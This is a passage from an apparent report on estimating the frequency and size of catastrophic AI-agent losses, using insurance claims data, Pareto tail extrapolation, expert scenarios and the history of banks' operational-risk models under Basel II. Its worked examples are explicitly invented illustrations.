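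The Closed Claims Project, in which American anaesthetists analyse confidential malpractice claims to find out what goes wrong, is an encouraging precedent. Deaths from anaesthesia fell from about 1 in 10,000 patients in the 1970s to 1 in 100,000 in the 1990s, and many observers give the project part of the credit. But anaesthesia produced a steady supply of similar accidents. Claims involving AI agents will be more varied, and lessons from them will go out of date sooner.

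Claims data understate very large losses because insurers currently limit AI cover to tens of millions of dollars. A $10 billion loss to one company would appear in their records as a claim of perhaps $50 million. Insurers also often exclude failures at the developer of the underlying model, which could affect many customers at once. Over 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents is in policies that don't mention AI, so many claims will probably have no label that analysts could use to find them. Claims data should therefore improve estimates of ordinary AI losses much sooner than estimates of disasters. Insurers could make the data more useful by recording the customer's total loss alongside the amount they paid, and noting whether AI was involved.

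Insurers can also learn from inspecting their customers. In the 1970s, nuclear insurers with very little data estimated the rate of serious incidents at about one in 400 reactor-years, while a government report estimated one in 20,000. A later study found that the insurers had the right order of magnitude. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* partly credits their inspections and engineering staff, although a single success could also be partly luck.

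### Scaling for size and choosing what is relevant

A loss at a small company might have been larger at a big one, so analysts may want to scale external losses before using them, but it is hard to know by how much. For example, a $100 million loss at a company with a hundredth of the revenue of the one being studied stays at $100 million if losses don't depend on size. It becomes $1 billion if losses grow with the square root of revenue, and $10 billion if they grow in proportion to revenue. The choice of scaling rule alone can therefore turn a smaller loss into one the size of the disasters being estimated.

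Banks never really solved the problem of scaling external loss data. In 2006 the Basel Committee found no bank with a workable method, and in the 2008 survey 29 of the 42 banks did no scaling. Nine adjusted for size, using measures such as assets or revenue. For AI, it is unclear whose size matters, because the harm from a faulty model may depend more on how many people use it and what they let it control than on the revenue of the company that built it.

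Most banks filtered their external data instead. In the survey, 88% selected losses by industry, business line or size of institution, and 57% by geography. Some filtering is necessary, since rogue-trading losses have little relevance to a bank with no traders. But an analyst who has seen the losses can nearly always find a reason why the largest one could not happen at their own bank. The Basel Committee also noticed that some banks had capped the size of the losses they put into their models, which has much the same effect as excluding the largest ones.

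Filtering can also distort the prior by reducing the measured spread between sources. If an analyst keeps only the sources that look alike, partial pooling will give those sources more weight. In the invented example, discarding a few unusual sources might reduce the standard deviation from 1.0 to 0.35. The weight on the AI record would then fall from 0.86 to 0.43, and the analyst would be more confident only because of what they had left out. As with near misses, it is safer to set the exclusion rules in advance and to publish the estimate with and without the excluded sources.

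### Hazards that the other sources lack

Even a perfect record of other technologies will be misleading if AI can cause harm in a way that they cannot. Partial pooling assumes that the AI rate comes from the same distribution as the others. If it doesn't, pooling pulls the estimate towards the rates of technologies that don't have the hazard. Analysts can't detect this error from the spread between the sources, because the hazard is missing from all of them.

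A failure in a widely used AI model may be such a hazard. Three developers supply the models behind over 80% of deployments, according to *Underwriting the Agent Economy*. Suppose 100 companies pool three years of records and find no serious failures. With 300 company-years, the upper limit on the rate of failures that affect one company at a time is about one in 100 company-years. But a flaw in a model they all use would affect them all at once, so they have only three years of evidence about such flaws. The upper limit for these is about one a year, and adding another thousand companies would not lower it. Xu and colleagues prove a related result for insurers: adding customers does not remove the variation in average claims caused by a shock they all share.

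Older AI records may lack the newest hazards too. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* estimates that AI incidents grew by about 100% a year between 2023 and 2025 while use grew by about 350%, so incidents per unit of use fell by roughly 80%. The largest harms seem to have become more severe over a similar period, from an invented refund policy in 2022 to lawsuits over deaths in 2025. The data are noisy, but if both trends are real, old records will overstate how often AI causes harm and understate how bad the harm can be.

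One check is to leave out each source in turn and try to predict it from the rest. Xu and colleagues did something similar with 1,000 records of coding agents at work, covering four types of customer. When they set prices without data from one type and then tested the prices on that type, the average error was $10 for customers who only let agents read files and $1,890 for those who used them in financial operations. The dollar error was therefore largest where the most money was at stake. The test was also easier than predicting real losses, because the researchers calculated the "true" losses from their own rules. This kind of check also can't reveal a hazard that is absent from every source.

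The analyst can instead use a scenario to estimate the missing hazard separately, then add it. In the invented example, a posterior mean of 0.43 losses a year, with one in a hundred assumed to exceed $10 billion, gives 0.0043 losses of that size a year. If experts think failures in a shared model would add another 0.004 a year, the total is 0.0083, or about once in 120 years instead of once in 233. The sum is valid only if neither the prior nor the assumed share of one in a hundred already allows for such failures, so the analyst has to ask whoever supplied them whether they included these failures.

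## Estimating losses larger than any on record

The estimates from the invented record have so far depended on the assumption, made without evidence, that one in a hundred losses above $100 million also exceeds $10 billion. To estimate this share, an analyst has to extrapolate from smaller losses, usually with a Pareto distribution.

### The Pareto distribution

Under a Pareto distribution, the share of losses above a threshold u that also exceed a higher level x is

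(x/u)^(−t).

Here t is the tail index. Going from $100 million to $10 billion is a factor of 100, so the share is 100^(−t). The table shows how much depends on t:

| Tail index | Share of $100 million losses above $1 billion | Above $10 billion | Above $100 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 20% | 4% | 0.8% |
| 1.0 | 10% | 1% | 0.1% |
| 1.5 | 3.2% | 0.1% | 0.003% |

The invented share of one in a hundred is therefore the same as assuming a tail index of 1.

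Bühlmann and colleagues note that if losses above one threshold follow a Pareto distribution, losses above any higher threshold follow a Pareto distribution with the same index. For example, if one in ten losses above $100 million exceeds $1 billion, then one in ten losses above $1 billion exceeds $10 billion. This makes extrapolation easy, but applying the same index to losses larger than any on record is a strong assumption.

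Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with very large or small values, gives some support for it. For a wide class of distributions, the losses above a threshold come closer and closer to a generalised Pareto distribution as the threshold rises. In that distribution, the share of losses above u that exceed x is

(1 + ξ(x − u)/β)^(−1/ξ),

where β sets the scale and ξ the shape. When ξ is positive, the tail index is 1/ξ, and if β also equals ξu, the formula reduces to the simple Pareto one. The class includes most distributions of practical interest, according to de Jongh, Raubenheimer and Gericke in *Construction of Forward-Looking Distributions Using Limited Historical Data and Scenario Assessments*, who consider the generalised Pareto a good choice for the tail.

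The theorem allows ξ to be zero or negative. If ξ is zero, the tail falls off much faster than it does when ξ is positive, and if ξ is negative, the tail stops at a maximum. The theorem also doesn't specify how high the threshold has to be. Suppose losses follow a lognormal distribution with a median of $3.2 million, in which one standard deviation corresponds to a factor of ten. Of the losses above $100 million, 9.3% exceed $1 billion. A Pareto distribution that matches this figure puts 0.86% of them above $10 billion, about two and a half times the true share of 0.35%. This error arises even though the share above $1 billion is known exactly.

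### Infinite means and caps

If t is 1 or less, the average loss is infinite. Suppose we sort losses into bands of $100 million to $1 billion, $1 billion to $10 billion, and so on. When t is 1, each band holds a tenth as many losses as the band below it, but those losses are ten times as large. Every band therefore adds about $230 million to the average, and there are infinitely many bands. When t is 0.7, each band adds twice as much as the one below.

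When t is above 1, the contributions shrink and the average loss above u is u × t/(t − 1). If u is $100 million, the average is $300 million at t = 1.5, $1.1 billion at t = 1.1 and $10.1 billion at t = 1.01.

Very simple processes can produce an infinite average, so getting one doesn't necessarily mean the model is broken. *Infinite-mean models in risk management* (2024) gives the example of picking a number at random between 0 and 1 and dividing 1 by it. The result follows a Pareto distribution with a tail index of 1. The paper describes infinite-mean models as particularly useful for catastrophic and operational risks. Each loss in such a model is finite, but there is no finite expected annual loss on which an insurer could base a premium.

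Diversification can stop working too, an issue that Neslehová, Embrechts and Chavez-Demoulin (2006) raised for banks with extremely heavy-tailed losses in *Infinite Mean Models and the LDA for Operational Risk*. Suppose an insurer covers two independent risks with the same Pareto tail exponent t. A very large total nearly always comes from a single loss, so the chance of exceeding a high level is about twice the chance for one risk. To bring the chance back to that of one risk, the insurer needs about 2^(1/t) times the capital it would hold for one risk. Two separate insurers would together need twice that capital. The multiplier is 1.6 at t = 1.5, so covering both risks together takes less capital than covering them separately, but at t = 0.7 it is 2.7, so covering them together takes more.

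Real losses have some upper limit. Babbel (2010), in *A Note on Scenario Analysis in the Measurement of Operational Risk Capital*, calls it unrealistic to treat many kinds of financial loss as unbounded. If we count every loss above a cap as equal to the cap, the average becomes finite:

| Tail index | Average loss with a cap of $1 trillion | With a cap of $100 trillion |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | $5.0 billion | $20.8 billion |
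| 1.0 | $1.0 billion | $1.5 billion |
| 1.5 | $0.3 billion | $0.3 billion |

The assumed cap on losses from a single AI event largely determines the average loss if the distribution has a heavy tail, but makes no difference if the tail is light. Hardly anyone could defend choosing a cap of $1 trillion over one of $100 trillion.

The cap has little effect on how often losses exceed $10 billion. Even if the analyst removes all losses above $1 trillion from the distribution and rescales the rest, the share above $10 billion at t = 0.7 falls only from 4.0% to 3.8%. A cap below $10 billion, however, would make that share zero by assumption.

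### Getting a tail index from experts

An analyst can calculate a tail index from an expert's answer to an easier question. If an expert thinks that a share q of the losses above u also exceeds a higher level T, then

t = −ln q / ln(T/u).

If one expert thinks that 1 in 20 losses above $100 million exceeds $1 billion, and another thinks 1 in 5 does, their estimates imply tail indices of about 1.3 and 0.7. Extrapolating to $10 billion squares each probability, giving 1 in 400 and 1 in 25, so the gap between the experts grows from a factor of 4 to a factor of 16.

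Asking experts about $10 billion directly would avoid this, but they may have nothing to base an answer on. De Jongh and colleagues describe a bank that asked its experts what loss they expected to be exceeded once in 7, 20 and 100 years. The bank chose 7 because it had seven years of reliable data, so the experts could use the largest loss on record to guide their first answer. De Jongh and colleagues doubt that experts can judge the hundred-year loss well, and suggest that a realistic limit is an event that happens about once in 30 years. In the invented example, with 0.43 losses above $100 million a year and a tail index of 1, the loss exceeded once in 30 years is about $1.3 billion. The analyst still has to extrapolate by a factor of about eight to reach $10 billion, which is exceeded once in 233 years.

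De Jongh and colleagues also recommend wording the question so that experts don't have to think about the total number of losses. Using the ratio between two answers removes the need for that total. If an expert expects a loss above $300 million once in 5 years and one above $3 billion once in 50 years, the frequency falls tenfold as the loss grows tenfold, so the tail index is 1, however many smaller losses there are.

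Asking about a third level can show whether a Pareto distribution fits the expert's views. Suppose an expert thinks that 1 in 5 losses above $100 million exceeds $1 billion and 1 in 100 exceeds $10 billion. The first answer implies a tail index of 0.7 and the second implies 1.0. Bühlmann and colleagues suggest a least-squares fit when experts give several answers, which here gives an index of 0.94. But the expert may believe that the tail gets lighter as losses grow, for example because governments would step in. Then no single index is right, and it would be better to use the answer about $10 billion directly.

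### How little the losses reveal

An analyst can also estimate the tail index from recorded losses. With K losses above u, the unbiased estimate is

(K − 1) / (the sum of ln(loss/u) over all K losses),

and its standard deviation is t/√(K − 2). If the true index is 1, the estimate will typically be this far off:

| Losses above $100 million | Tail index within one standard deviation | Implied share above $10 billion |
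|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.65 to 1.35 | 5.1% to 0.2% |
| 27 | 0.8 to 1.2 | 2.5% to 0.4% |
| 102 | 0.9 to 1.1 | 1.6% to 0.6% |

With ten losses, the share is uncertain by a factor of 26, and the error will be larger than that about a third of the time. With one loss, as in the invented record, the formula is useless because it gives a tail index of zero whatever the size of the loss. A tail index calculated from the costly events that Xu and colleagues listed would mostly reflect how they chose those events.

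The estimate is also very sensitive to the largest loss. Ten losses of $200 million each give a tail index of 1.3 and an estimated 0.25% of losses above $10 billion. If one of the ten had been $20 billion instead, the index would be 0.78 and the share 2.8%. A single event can therefore raise the estimated share elevenfold, and the risk will look low until such an event occurs.

### Combining frequency and severity

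We can now multiply the frequency of losses above $100 million by the share that exceeds $10 billion. The invented example gave three frequencies: 0.43 a year from the prior and the record, 0.72 after adding one expert, and 0.87 after adding four experts and treating them as independent. The table gives the yearly rate of losses above $10 billion, with the average time between them in brackets:

| Losses above $100 million a year | t = 0.7 | t = 1.0 | t = 1.5 |
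|---|---|---|---|
| 0.43 | 0.017 (58 years) | 0.0043 (233 years) | 0.00043 (2,300 years) |
| 0.72 | 0.029 (35 years) | 0.0072 (139 years) | 0.00072 (1,400 years) |
| 0.87 | 0.035 (29 years) | 0.0087 (115 years) | 0.00087 (1,100 years) |

The rates run from about 0.0004 to 0.035, a factor of 80. The choice of frequency accounts for a factor of 2 and the tail index for a factor of 40. An analyst with time for only one more expert interview would do best to ask about the tail index. Similarly, in research on banks, de Jongh, de Wet and colleagues write in *Combining scenario and historical data in the loss distribution approach* that the accuracy of the severity tail matters more than anything else for a reasonable estimate of capital.

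An analyst who can't choose between tail indices should average the shares they imply, not the indices. If 0.7 and 1.5 are equally plausible, the average share of losses above $100 million that also exceed $10 billion is 2%. Using the average index of 1.1 instead gives a share of only 0.6%. At 0.43 losses above $100 million a year, a loss above $10 billion would occur about once in 114 years with the first share and once in 369 with the second. Nearly all of the 2% comes from the possibility that the index is 0.7, so ruling out that value would change the estimate far more than refining the other one.

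Multiplying an average frequency by an average share also assumes the two are unrelated, but someone who expects AI losses to be common may also expect them to be huge. Suppose the true frequency is equally likely to be 0.87 a year with t = 0.7 or 0.43 a year with t = 1.5. The average rate of losses above $10 billion is then 0.0175 a year. Multiplying the average frequency by the average share gives 0.0133, which is about a quarter too low. This error is small compared with the uncertainty about t, but it is easy to avoid by asking each expert for both quantities and multiplying before averaging.

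### Adding scenarios

Scenarios can supply information about losses larger than any in the record. The simplest way to use a scenario is to add its loss to the record as pseudo-data, as though it had happened, but this overstates the loss's frequency when the record is too short. Suppose experts expect criminals to cause a $10 billion loss through an accounting update once in 250 years. Adding this loss to 3 exposure-years of data makes it appear to happen once in 3 years, which is 83 times too often. If the one recorded loss was $200 million, the formula for the tail index now gives 0.19, which implies that 42% of losses above $100 million would exceed $10 billion.

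Dutta and Babbel (2014), in *Scenario Analysis in the Measurement of Operational Risk Capital*, blame this kind of mistake for many of the absurdly large capital figures that banks calculated from scenarios. They add that it can also make estimates too low. For example, a loss that experts expect once every 2.5 years should be added to a five-year record twice, not once.

Dutta and Babbel also saw banks fit the severity distribution to two figures from a scenario, treating the most likely loss as the median and the worst case as the 99th percentile or higher. If the most likely loss is $200 million and the worst case is $10 billion, placing the worst case at the 99th percentile gives a tail index of 1. But "worst case" has no fixed meaning. Placing it at the 95th percentile gives an index of 0.65, and placing it at the 99.9th gives 1.5. Between those two choices, the estimated probability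 of a loss above $10 billion changes by a factor of 50, even though the experts' figures are the same.

### Scenarios as a prior on the tail index

A Bayesian analyst can put a prior on the tail index, as with the frequency. Lambrigger and colleagues use a gamma distribution with shape a and rate b. After K losses, the shape becomes a + K, and the rate becomes b plus the sum of ln(loss/u). The average share of losses above $10 billion is

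(b / (b + ln 100))^a.

Suppose a and b are both 10, so that the tail index t has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.32. The average share is 2.3%, more than twice the share at t = 1, because low values of t raise the average. It falls to 1.9% if the one recorded loss was $200 million and rises to 3.6% if it was $2 billion. The size of the loss therefore affects the estimate, even though one loss is useless by itself.

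The model can treat an expert's estimate of the tail index as an imperfect measurement, using the same kind of formula as for the frequency. With the $200 million loss and no expert estimate, the most likely index is 0.94. An expert estimate of 0.7, with a typical error of 32%, lowers it to 0.81.

To estimate the tail index t from a scenario, the analyst has to divide the scenario's frequency by the frequency of all losses above $100 million. For a scenario with a frequency of 0.004 a year, dividing by 0.43 implies a tail index of 1.02, while dividing by 0.87 implies 1.17. These are upper limits, because any other way of losing $10 billion would raise the share of losses that reach that size and lower the index. An analyst who later revises the frequency of losses above $100 million has to revise the tail index too.

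A gamma prior always leaves some chance that t is below 1, which makes the mean loss infinite. Lambrigger and colleagues mention that an analyst who wants a finite mean can restrict t to values above 1. In this example, the restriction would rule out any share above 1% before the analyst looks at the evidence. It may also leave the mean infinite. The mean is finite for each value of t above 1, but it grows so fast as t approaches 1 that its average over the prior is infinite unless the prior gives almost no weight to values just above 1. A cap on losses makes the mean finite without excluding heavy tails.

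### Dutta and Babbel's change of measure

Dutta and Babbel wanted to use a scenario's frequency correctly while still starting from the bank's own losses. They first fit frequency and severity distributions to the recorded losses. Experts then describe a scenario as a range of losses and how many times they expect a loss in that range over a given period, such as one loss of $10 billion to $20 billion in 250 years.

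A computer uses the fitted distributions to simulate that many years of losses and counts how many fall in the range. If there are fewer than the experts expect, it draws the missing ones from the part of the fitted distribution inside the range and adds them. It then fits the same type of distribution to the enlarged set of losses. The computer runs this process at least 10,000 times, and the analyst takes the median result.

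The "change of measure" is the probability of the scenario's range under the new distribution divided by its probability under the old one. A value near 1 means the scenario added little. Dutta and Babbel say a very high value could mean that the original distribution is wrong, that the scenario is nearly impossible, or that the risk is uninsurable, but the value doesn't show which is true.

Dutta and Babbel tried the method on 16 scenarios from a large financial institution, with five types of severity distribution. All five passed the usual statistical tests of fit to the recorded losses. Yet for the most extreme scenario, the change of measure with all 16 scenarios included ranged from 2.7 for the loglogistic distribution to 34 for the lognormal. Distributions that fit the recorded losses acceptably therefore differed widely in the tail. Dutta and Babbel prefer the loglogistic because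 it needed the least adjustment, but choosing a distribution this way and then adjusting it uses the same scenarios twice.

The method can also leave the estimate far from what the experts said. Suppose we start with 0.43 losses above $100 million a year and a tail index of 1.5, and add the experts' scenario of one loss between $10 billion and $20 billion every 250 years. The simulated 250 years contain about 108 losses, of which only 0.07 on average fall in the scenario's range, so the computer nearly always adds one. Fitting a Pareto distribution to all 109 lowers the tail index only to about 1.42, because the many ordinary losses outweigh the added one. The estimated frequency of losses above $10 billion rises from about once in 2,300 years to about once in 1,600, although the experts expected one every 250 years from this scenario alone.

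Other features of the method also raise the estimate. It adds losses when a simulation has too few but never removes any when it has too many. Dutta and Babbel chose this because they did not want scenarios to make a bank look safer than its record does. As a result, even a scenario that agrees perfectly with the record raises the estimate somewhat. If both imply an average of one loss in the scenario's range, 37% of simulations will have none and gain one, while those with two or more will keep them all. Narrowing the range without lowering the frequency also makes the scenario look worse than the experts intended.

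Babbel and Dutta both cite the method's stability, meaning that the fitted parameters barely vary between simulations. This shows that enough simulations were run, but it doesn't show that the tail is right, because every simulation starts from the same fitted distribution and is affected by any error in it.

The main obstacle to using the method for AI is the amount of data it needs. Dutta and Babbel say that it can't work from scenarios alone, and that results may become unstable when the number of scenarios exceeds 5–10% of the number of losses in a year. Even one scenario would therefore need at least 10 to 20 recorded losses a year, and the invented record has only one loss in three years. A prior on the tail index can work with that little data, so it is the better choice here. For AI, the most useful part of Dutta and Babbel's work is their insistence that a scenario's loss always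 be considered together with its frequency.

### Mechanisms absent from the record

Using a Pareto tail means treating a $10 billion loss as a larger version of a $100 million loss. This is reasonable if the same process causes both, as when a fraud goes undetected for longer than usual. It is much less reasonable if enormous losses come from something that rarely causes moderate ones, such as the failure of a widely shared AI model. Even many records of $100 million frauds would not show how likely such a failure is.

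Suppose that ordinary failures cause 0.43 losses above $100 million a year, with a tail index of 1.5, and that a second mechanism causes only 0.02 a year, with an index of 0.7. The yearly rates at each level are:

| Loss above | Ordinary failures | Second mechanism |
|---|---|---|
| $100 million | 0.43 | 0.02 |
| $1 billion | 0.014 | 0.0040 |
| $10 billion | 0.00043 | 0.00080 |
| $100 billion | 0.000014 | 0.00016 |

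The second mechanism causes 4% of the losses above $100 million but 65% of those above $10 billion. There is a 94% chance that 3 exposure-years contain no example of it. Even if an analyst knew everything about ordinary failures, the true rate of losses above $10 billion would be almost three times their estimate. Extreme value theory does not help, because the tail index of the combined losses approaches 0.7 only well above $10 billion, where there are no data.

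Cope's *Combining scenario analysis with loss data in operational risk quantification* treats a bank's losses as the sum of several "loss-generating mechanisms". The analyst identifies the mechanisms, analyses scenarios for each one, and combines the results with any relevant historical losses. An analyst of AI losses could give fraud, faulty agents and failures of a shared model each their own frequency and tail index, then add up the rates of losses above $10 billion.

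Dividing a short record among several mechanisms leaves even less data for each. For a mechanism with no recorded losses, the frequency and the tail index rest entirely on judgement, and someone has to think of the mechanism first. Still, separate estimates seem better than a single Pareto tail for all AI losses, because with a single tail the record of frauds determines the estimate for failures unrelated to fraud.

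Perrier (2025), in *Threshold Crossings as Tail Events for Catastrophic AI Risk*, tries to derive the tail of the loss distribution from a toy model of how losses occur. In the model, an AI system causes no loss until some quantity crosses a threshold, when the system jumps to a harmful state. The quantity might be the computing power used in training or the intensity of attacks on the system's safeguards. Perrier argues that the resulting losses can have a Pareto-like tail.

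Whether losses have a Pareto-like tail depends on how they vary with distance past the threshold. If the loss is largest just past the threshold, and proportional to 1 divided by the distance past it, the tail index is 1, as it is when we divide 1 by a random number. If the loss instead grows with that distance, as in Perrier's working example, the tail is Pareto-like only when the quantity itself has such a tail. A normally distributed quantity would produce a much lighter tail. Nobody has identified the quantity or measured its distribution, so we can't use the model to choose a tail index for a real estimate. The model does illustrate the limits of a quiet record, since years without harm are evidence that the system seldom crosses the threshold but don't show how large the loss would be when it does.

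## How banks combined the same evidence and why regulators ended it

Banks have already tried to estimate losses larger than any on their records. Under the AMA, a higher estimate meant that a bank needed more capital, which is expensive for its shareholders.

### What Basel II required

A bank that did not want to build a model could instead hold capital equal to 15% of its gross income, or 12% to 18% depending on the line of business. Basel II left the AMA optional, but the United States made it compulsory for its largest banks.

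The AMA required banks to use four kinds of evidence and hold enough capital for all but one year in a thousand (the 99.9% level), but it set few other rules. The Basel Committee did not specify a model or a loss distribution, because methods were still developing. Each bank chose its own weights for the four kinds of evidence and had to show that its approach was "credible, transparent, well-documented and verifiable". The rules suggested relying more on scenarios and control factors where a bank had few recorded losses and a heavy tail. A credibility weight has a similar effect when the record is short.

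### How banks mixed the evidence

In its 2008 survey of 42 banks, the Basel Committee asked how much each kind of evidence contributed to capital. These are the median answers, in per cent:

| | All banks | Australia | Europe | Japan | North America |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scenarios | 55 | 50 | 64 | 84 | 33 |
| External data | 37 | 27 | 38 | – | 37 |
| Own losses | 31 | 16 | 36 | 15 | 50 |
| Business environment and controls | 11 | – | 19 | – | 8 |

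Each figure covers only the banks that used that kind of evidence directly, so the columns don't add up to 100. A dash means too few banks used that evidence to give a median.

Some of this variation made sense. Japanese banks had recorded unusually few losses for their size, so they needed scenarios more. But the figures also varied a lot between individual banks. Among those that used scenarios directly, the middle half gave scenarios from 33% to 84% of the total.

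Banks also disagreed about how to combine the evidence. Twelve made separate calculations for scenarios and losses. Twelve added scenario losses to the recorded ones, which exaggerates the frequency of the scenario losses if the record is too short. Four used scenarios alone, and 17 used a method that was not on the Committee's list. Bayesian updating was not on the list, so the history of the AMA is only a weak test of the formal models that statisticians were proposing at the time.

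Of the 42 banks, 39 used the Poisson distribution to model the frequency of losses. They agreed much less about severity, which matters more for the tail. The lognormal was the most popular choice for fitting all losses with one distribution, but only 14 banks used it that way.

### The 2008 exercise

The survey was part of a larger exercise. According to the Basel Committee's *Results from the 2008 Loss Data Collection Exercise for Operational Risk* (2009), 121 banks from 17 countries took part, and 119 of them submitted a total of 10.6 million losses worth €59.6 billion. The 20 largest losses made up 29.5% of that amount, yet the median bank had no recorded loss of €10 million or more.

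Banks used scenarios to fill the gap. Sixty-five banks submitted 9,687 scenarios, and at many banks those above €10 million outnumbered recorded losses of that size by about twenty to one. The difference in expected losses was much smaller, because a scenario that should happen once in 200 years adds only 0.005 a year to the expected frequency. When the Committee added up the frequencies, the scenarios at the median bank implied about 2.4 times as many losses above €10 million as the record did.

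At the typical bank, the scenarios implied a loss above €88 million once in 100 years and one above €194 million once in 1,000 years. The thousand-year loss was only 2.2 times the hundred-year loss, which corresponds to a tail index of about 2.9 if the tail is Pareto. With an index of 1, the thousand-year loss would have been about €880 million. The 2.9 is rough because the two loss figures are medians and may come from different banks, but it is a surprisingly thin tail for a risk that had destroyed Barings. One possible reason is that the scenarios include no loss larger than the largest one anybody wrote down.

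Even after a disaster made the news, banks' scenarios did not necessarily include losses as large. In January 2008 the French bank Société Générale revealed that a rogue trader had lost it about $7 billion. The Committee sent out its questionnaire in May, and the largest unauthorised-trading scenario the Committee lists is about €1.2 billion, roughly a quarter of that loss. But only some banks described their scenarios, and a bank with a small trading floor can't lose as much as Société Générale. Experts could also imagine very large losses, since one scenario in the exercise put the loss at €101 billion.

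### What happened after the financial crisis

Most of the loss records in the exercise ended in December 2007 or March 2008, so they missed nearly all the consequences of the financial crisis. Ames, Schuermann and Scott (2015), in *Bank Capital for Operational Risk*, report that US regulators fined financial institutions $31.3 billion in 2012, $43.4 billion in 2013 and $61.7 billion in 2014. These fines total about $136 billion, compared with about $94 billion, at the exchange rate of the time, for all the losses that 119 banks had submitted in 2008.

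Bank of America alone agreed to a $16.65 billion settlement in 2014. *Will billion-dollar fines skew op risk for years to come?* describes it as the largest penalty until then for malpractice before and during the crisis. The settlement was about 54 times the typical bank's thousand-year loss.

This comparison can't show that the experts were wrong by a factor of 54. The €194 million is a median across banks of very different sizes, and a large bank will have more losses above any given level than a small one. The Committee did not publish individual banks' figures, so we can't compare Bank of America's settlement with its own scenarios. We also chose that bank because it had the largest penalty. Even if 100 banks had all estimated their thousand-year losses perfectly, and their losses were independent, there would be about an even chance that at least one would exceed its estimate within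 seven years.

But chance is a poor explanation for so many enormous settlements in so few years. Many of them shared a cause, careless mortgage lending, and five banks shared a single $25 billion settlement over how they had serviced mortgages. Models that treated losses as independent could not produce a cluster like this. Ames and colleagues add that the same bad practice affected both the number and the size of claims, which most models also treated as unrelated.

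Commentators still disagree about how badly the capital fell short. GlobalCapital's opinion piece *Just scrap operational risk* calls banks' modelled figures "totally inadequate" for the losses they suffered. The Bank Policy Institute, a lobby group, notes that even crisis losses stayed below 30% of the capital that a standardised formula would have required, according to Advisor Perspectives' *Fed Runs Fool's Errand on Bank Capital Rules* (2023). They could both be right, because the lobby group compared the losses with the capital required under a much tougher rule that US regulators proposed in 2023, not with the capital banks had calculated for themselves.

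### One loss in the wrong category

The clearest evidence that the models were fragile comes from an anonymised US bank that Ames and colleagues describe. They fitted a lognormal distribution to one category of the bank's losses, which means choosing one number for the size of a typical loss and another for how widely losses vary. Many pairs of numbers fitted almost equally well, because a lower typical loss with more variation could explain the record about as well as a higher typical loss with less. These pairs gave similar estimates for ordinary losses, but they implied that the bank should hold $500 million, $1 billion or $5 billion in capital, depending on the pair chosen.

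Ames and Schuermann worked for a consultancy, and Scott advised State Street, a bank subject to the rules, so all three may have been sympathetic to banks' complaints. But Curti, Migueis and Stewart, economists in the Federal Reserve System, described a similar problem in *Benchmarking Operational Risk Stress Testing Models* (2019). They wrote that the models banks use to project losses in a crisis are often sensitive to assumptions and to changes in the data.

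A new loss could change the estimate greatly, depending on the category in which the bank filed it. Banks had to assign each loss to one category, even when it had several causes. For example, when some banks rigged LIBOR, a benchmark interest rate, the resulting losses could be classed as either internal fraud or an improper business practice. Ames and colleagues say that a large loss might have no visible effect on capital in one category and "blow up" the model in another.

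A hypothetical bank shows how this happens. Over ten years, one category has 1,000 losses above $1 million and another has only ten. Both have an estimated tail index of 1.5, which gives thousand-year losses of about $2.2 billion for the large category and $100 million for the small one. The bank then loses $1 billion. Filing the loss in the large category raises that category's thousand-year loss by about 8%. Filing it in the small category lowers that category's tail index to 0.77 and raises its thousand-year loss to about $8.4 billion, 84 times the earlier estimate.

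Losses at other banks could have the same effect, because most banks added external data to their models. Fines on the banks that helped to set LIBOR could raise the required capital of a bank that never had. That bank would struggle to get the fines excluded, because it could not prove that an anonymous loss in the ORX data was irrelevant. If fifty banks each add the same loss to their own records at full weight, one event is counted fifty times. Partial pooling would have given such a loss less weight.

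### Incentives to report a low risk

Banks had reason to prefer low estimates, so US regulators worried that they would write mild scenarios and rate their own controls too favourably. According to Ames and colleagues, banks widely believed that US regulators would let scenarios and control ratings raise a bank's required capital but never lower it.

This made it harder for a bank to argue for a lower capital requirement, but it created another bad incentive. A team that thought of an alarming new scenario could increase its own bank's requirement, but fixing a weakness would not reduce it, and the loss that had exposed the weakness stayed in the data. Ames and colleagues wanted regulators to review scenarios and controls thoroughly and sometimes allow them to reduce the requirement. This would have rewarded better safeguards, but regulators would have had to spot biased scenarios.

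It is harder to show that banks understated their risk. In the 2008 exercise, the typical AMA bank held capital equal to 10.8% of its gross income, compared with 12.8% at banks that used simpler methods. AMA banks also had more frequent large losses for their size. For each loss above €100,000 that they recorded in a year, they held €16.9 million of capital, while the other banks held €28.9 million. The Basel Committee suggests that part of this gap arose because AMA banks were better at recording their losses. In North America the gap slightly reversed when the Committee counted only losses above €1 million.

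Later evidence from the Federal Reserve's stress tests also suggests that some banks were optimistic. In these tests, banks project their losses over nine quarters of an imagined crisis. Curti and colleagues compared the projections of 38 banks with each bank's worst nine quarters on record. The median projection was 1.5 times as high as the recorded losses, but about a quarter of the banks projected no more than they had already lost. Some of these banks may have had good reasons to think that their worst losses would not recur, but wishful thinking could also explain the figures.

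### Why supervisors could not compare the models

Supervisors can test models of market risk, the risk of losing money when prices move, by giving several banks the same imaginary portfolio. When the Basel Committee did this with 15 banks, the highest capital figure was two to three times the lowest. Supervisors can't test operational risk this way because they can't give every bank the same staff, computers and lawsuits. Ames and colleagues cite work by Kuritzkes and Scott that found a tenfold range for operational risk, and a later comment by Kuritzkes that put the range as high as twenty to one.

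According to GlobalCapital's piece, however, most banks' figures were quite close together. The 2008 exercise gives this some support, since the middle half of AMA banks held capital equal to between 8.4% and 13.8% of their gross income, though the extremes could still have been far apart. Agreement would not have shown that the figures were right, because banks knew roughly how much capital the simple formulas would require and may have considered a result near that amount reasonable.

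Watching whether banks ran short of capital would have done little to show whether their estimates were right. Suppose a bank's capital covered losses in only 99 years out of 100, instead of 999 out of 1,000. Its risk of running short would be ten times too high, but it would still have a 90% chance of getting through ten years without a shortfall. Scenarios are even harder to check. Curti and colleagues note that a supervisor would need a history of estimates made in the same way, from experts who could tell a once-in-ten-years event from a once-in-twenty-years one.

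National supervisors' choices made comparison even harder. In mid-2014, operational risk made up a median of 24% of total risk-weighted assets, the figure that determines a bank's required capital, at eight large US banks. In 2012, the average at 16 banks in Europe, Australia and Canada was 13%. Either US banks had about twice as much operational risk or, as Ames and colleagues think more likely, US regulators had approved much more cautious models. US regulators insisted on tying the models closely to loss data, while European regulators accepted more judgement.

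### Withdrawal and replacement

In March 2016 the Basel Committee proposed abolishing the AMA. Its *Standardised Measurement Approach for operational risk* (2016) gives two reasons: the AMA was too complex, and banks' models differed so much that people were losing confidence in reported capital ratios. The Committee adopted a revised version of the replacement in December 2017.
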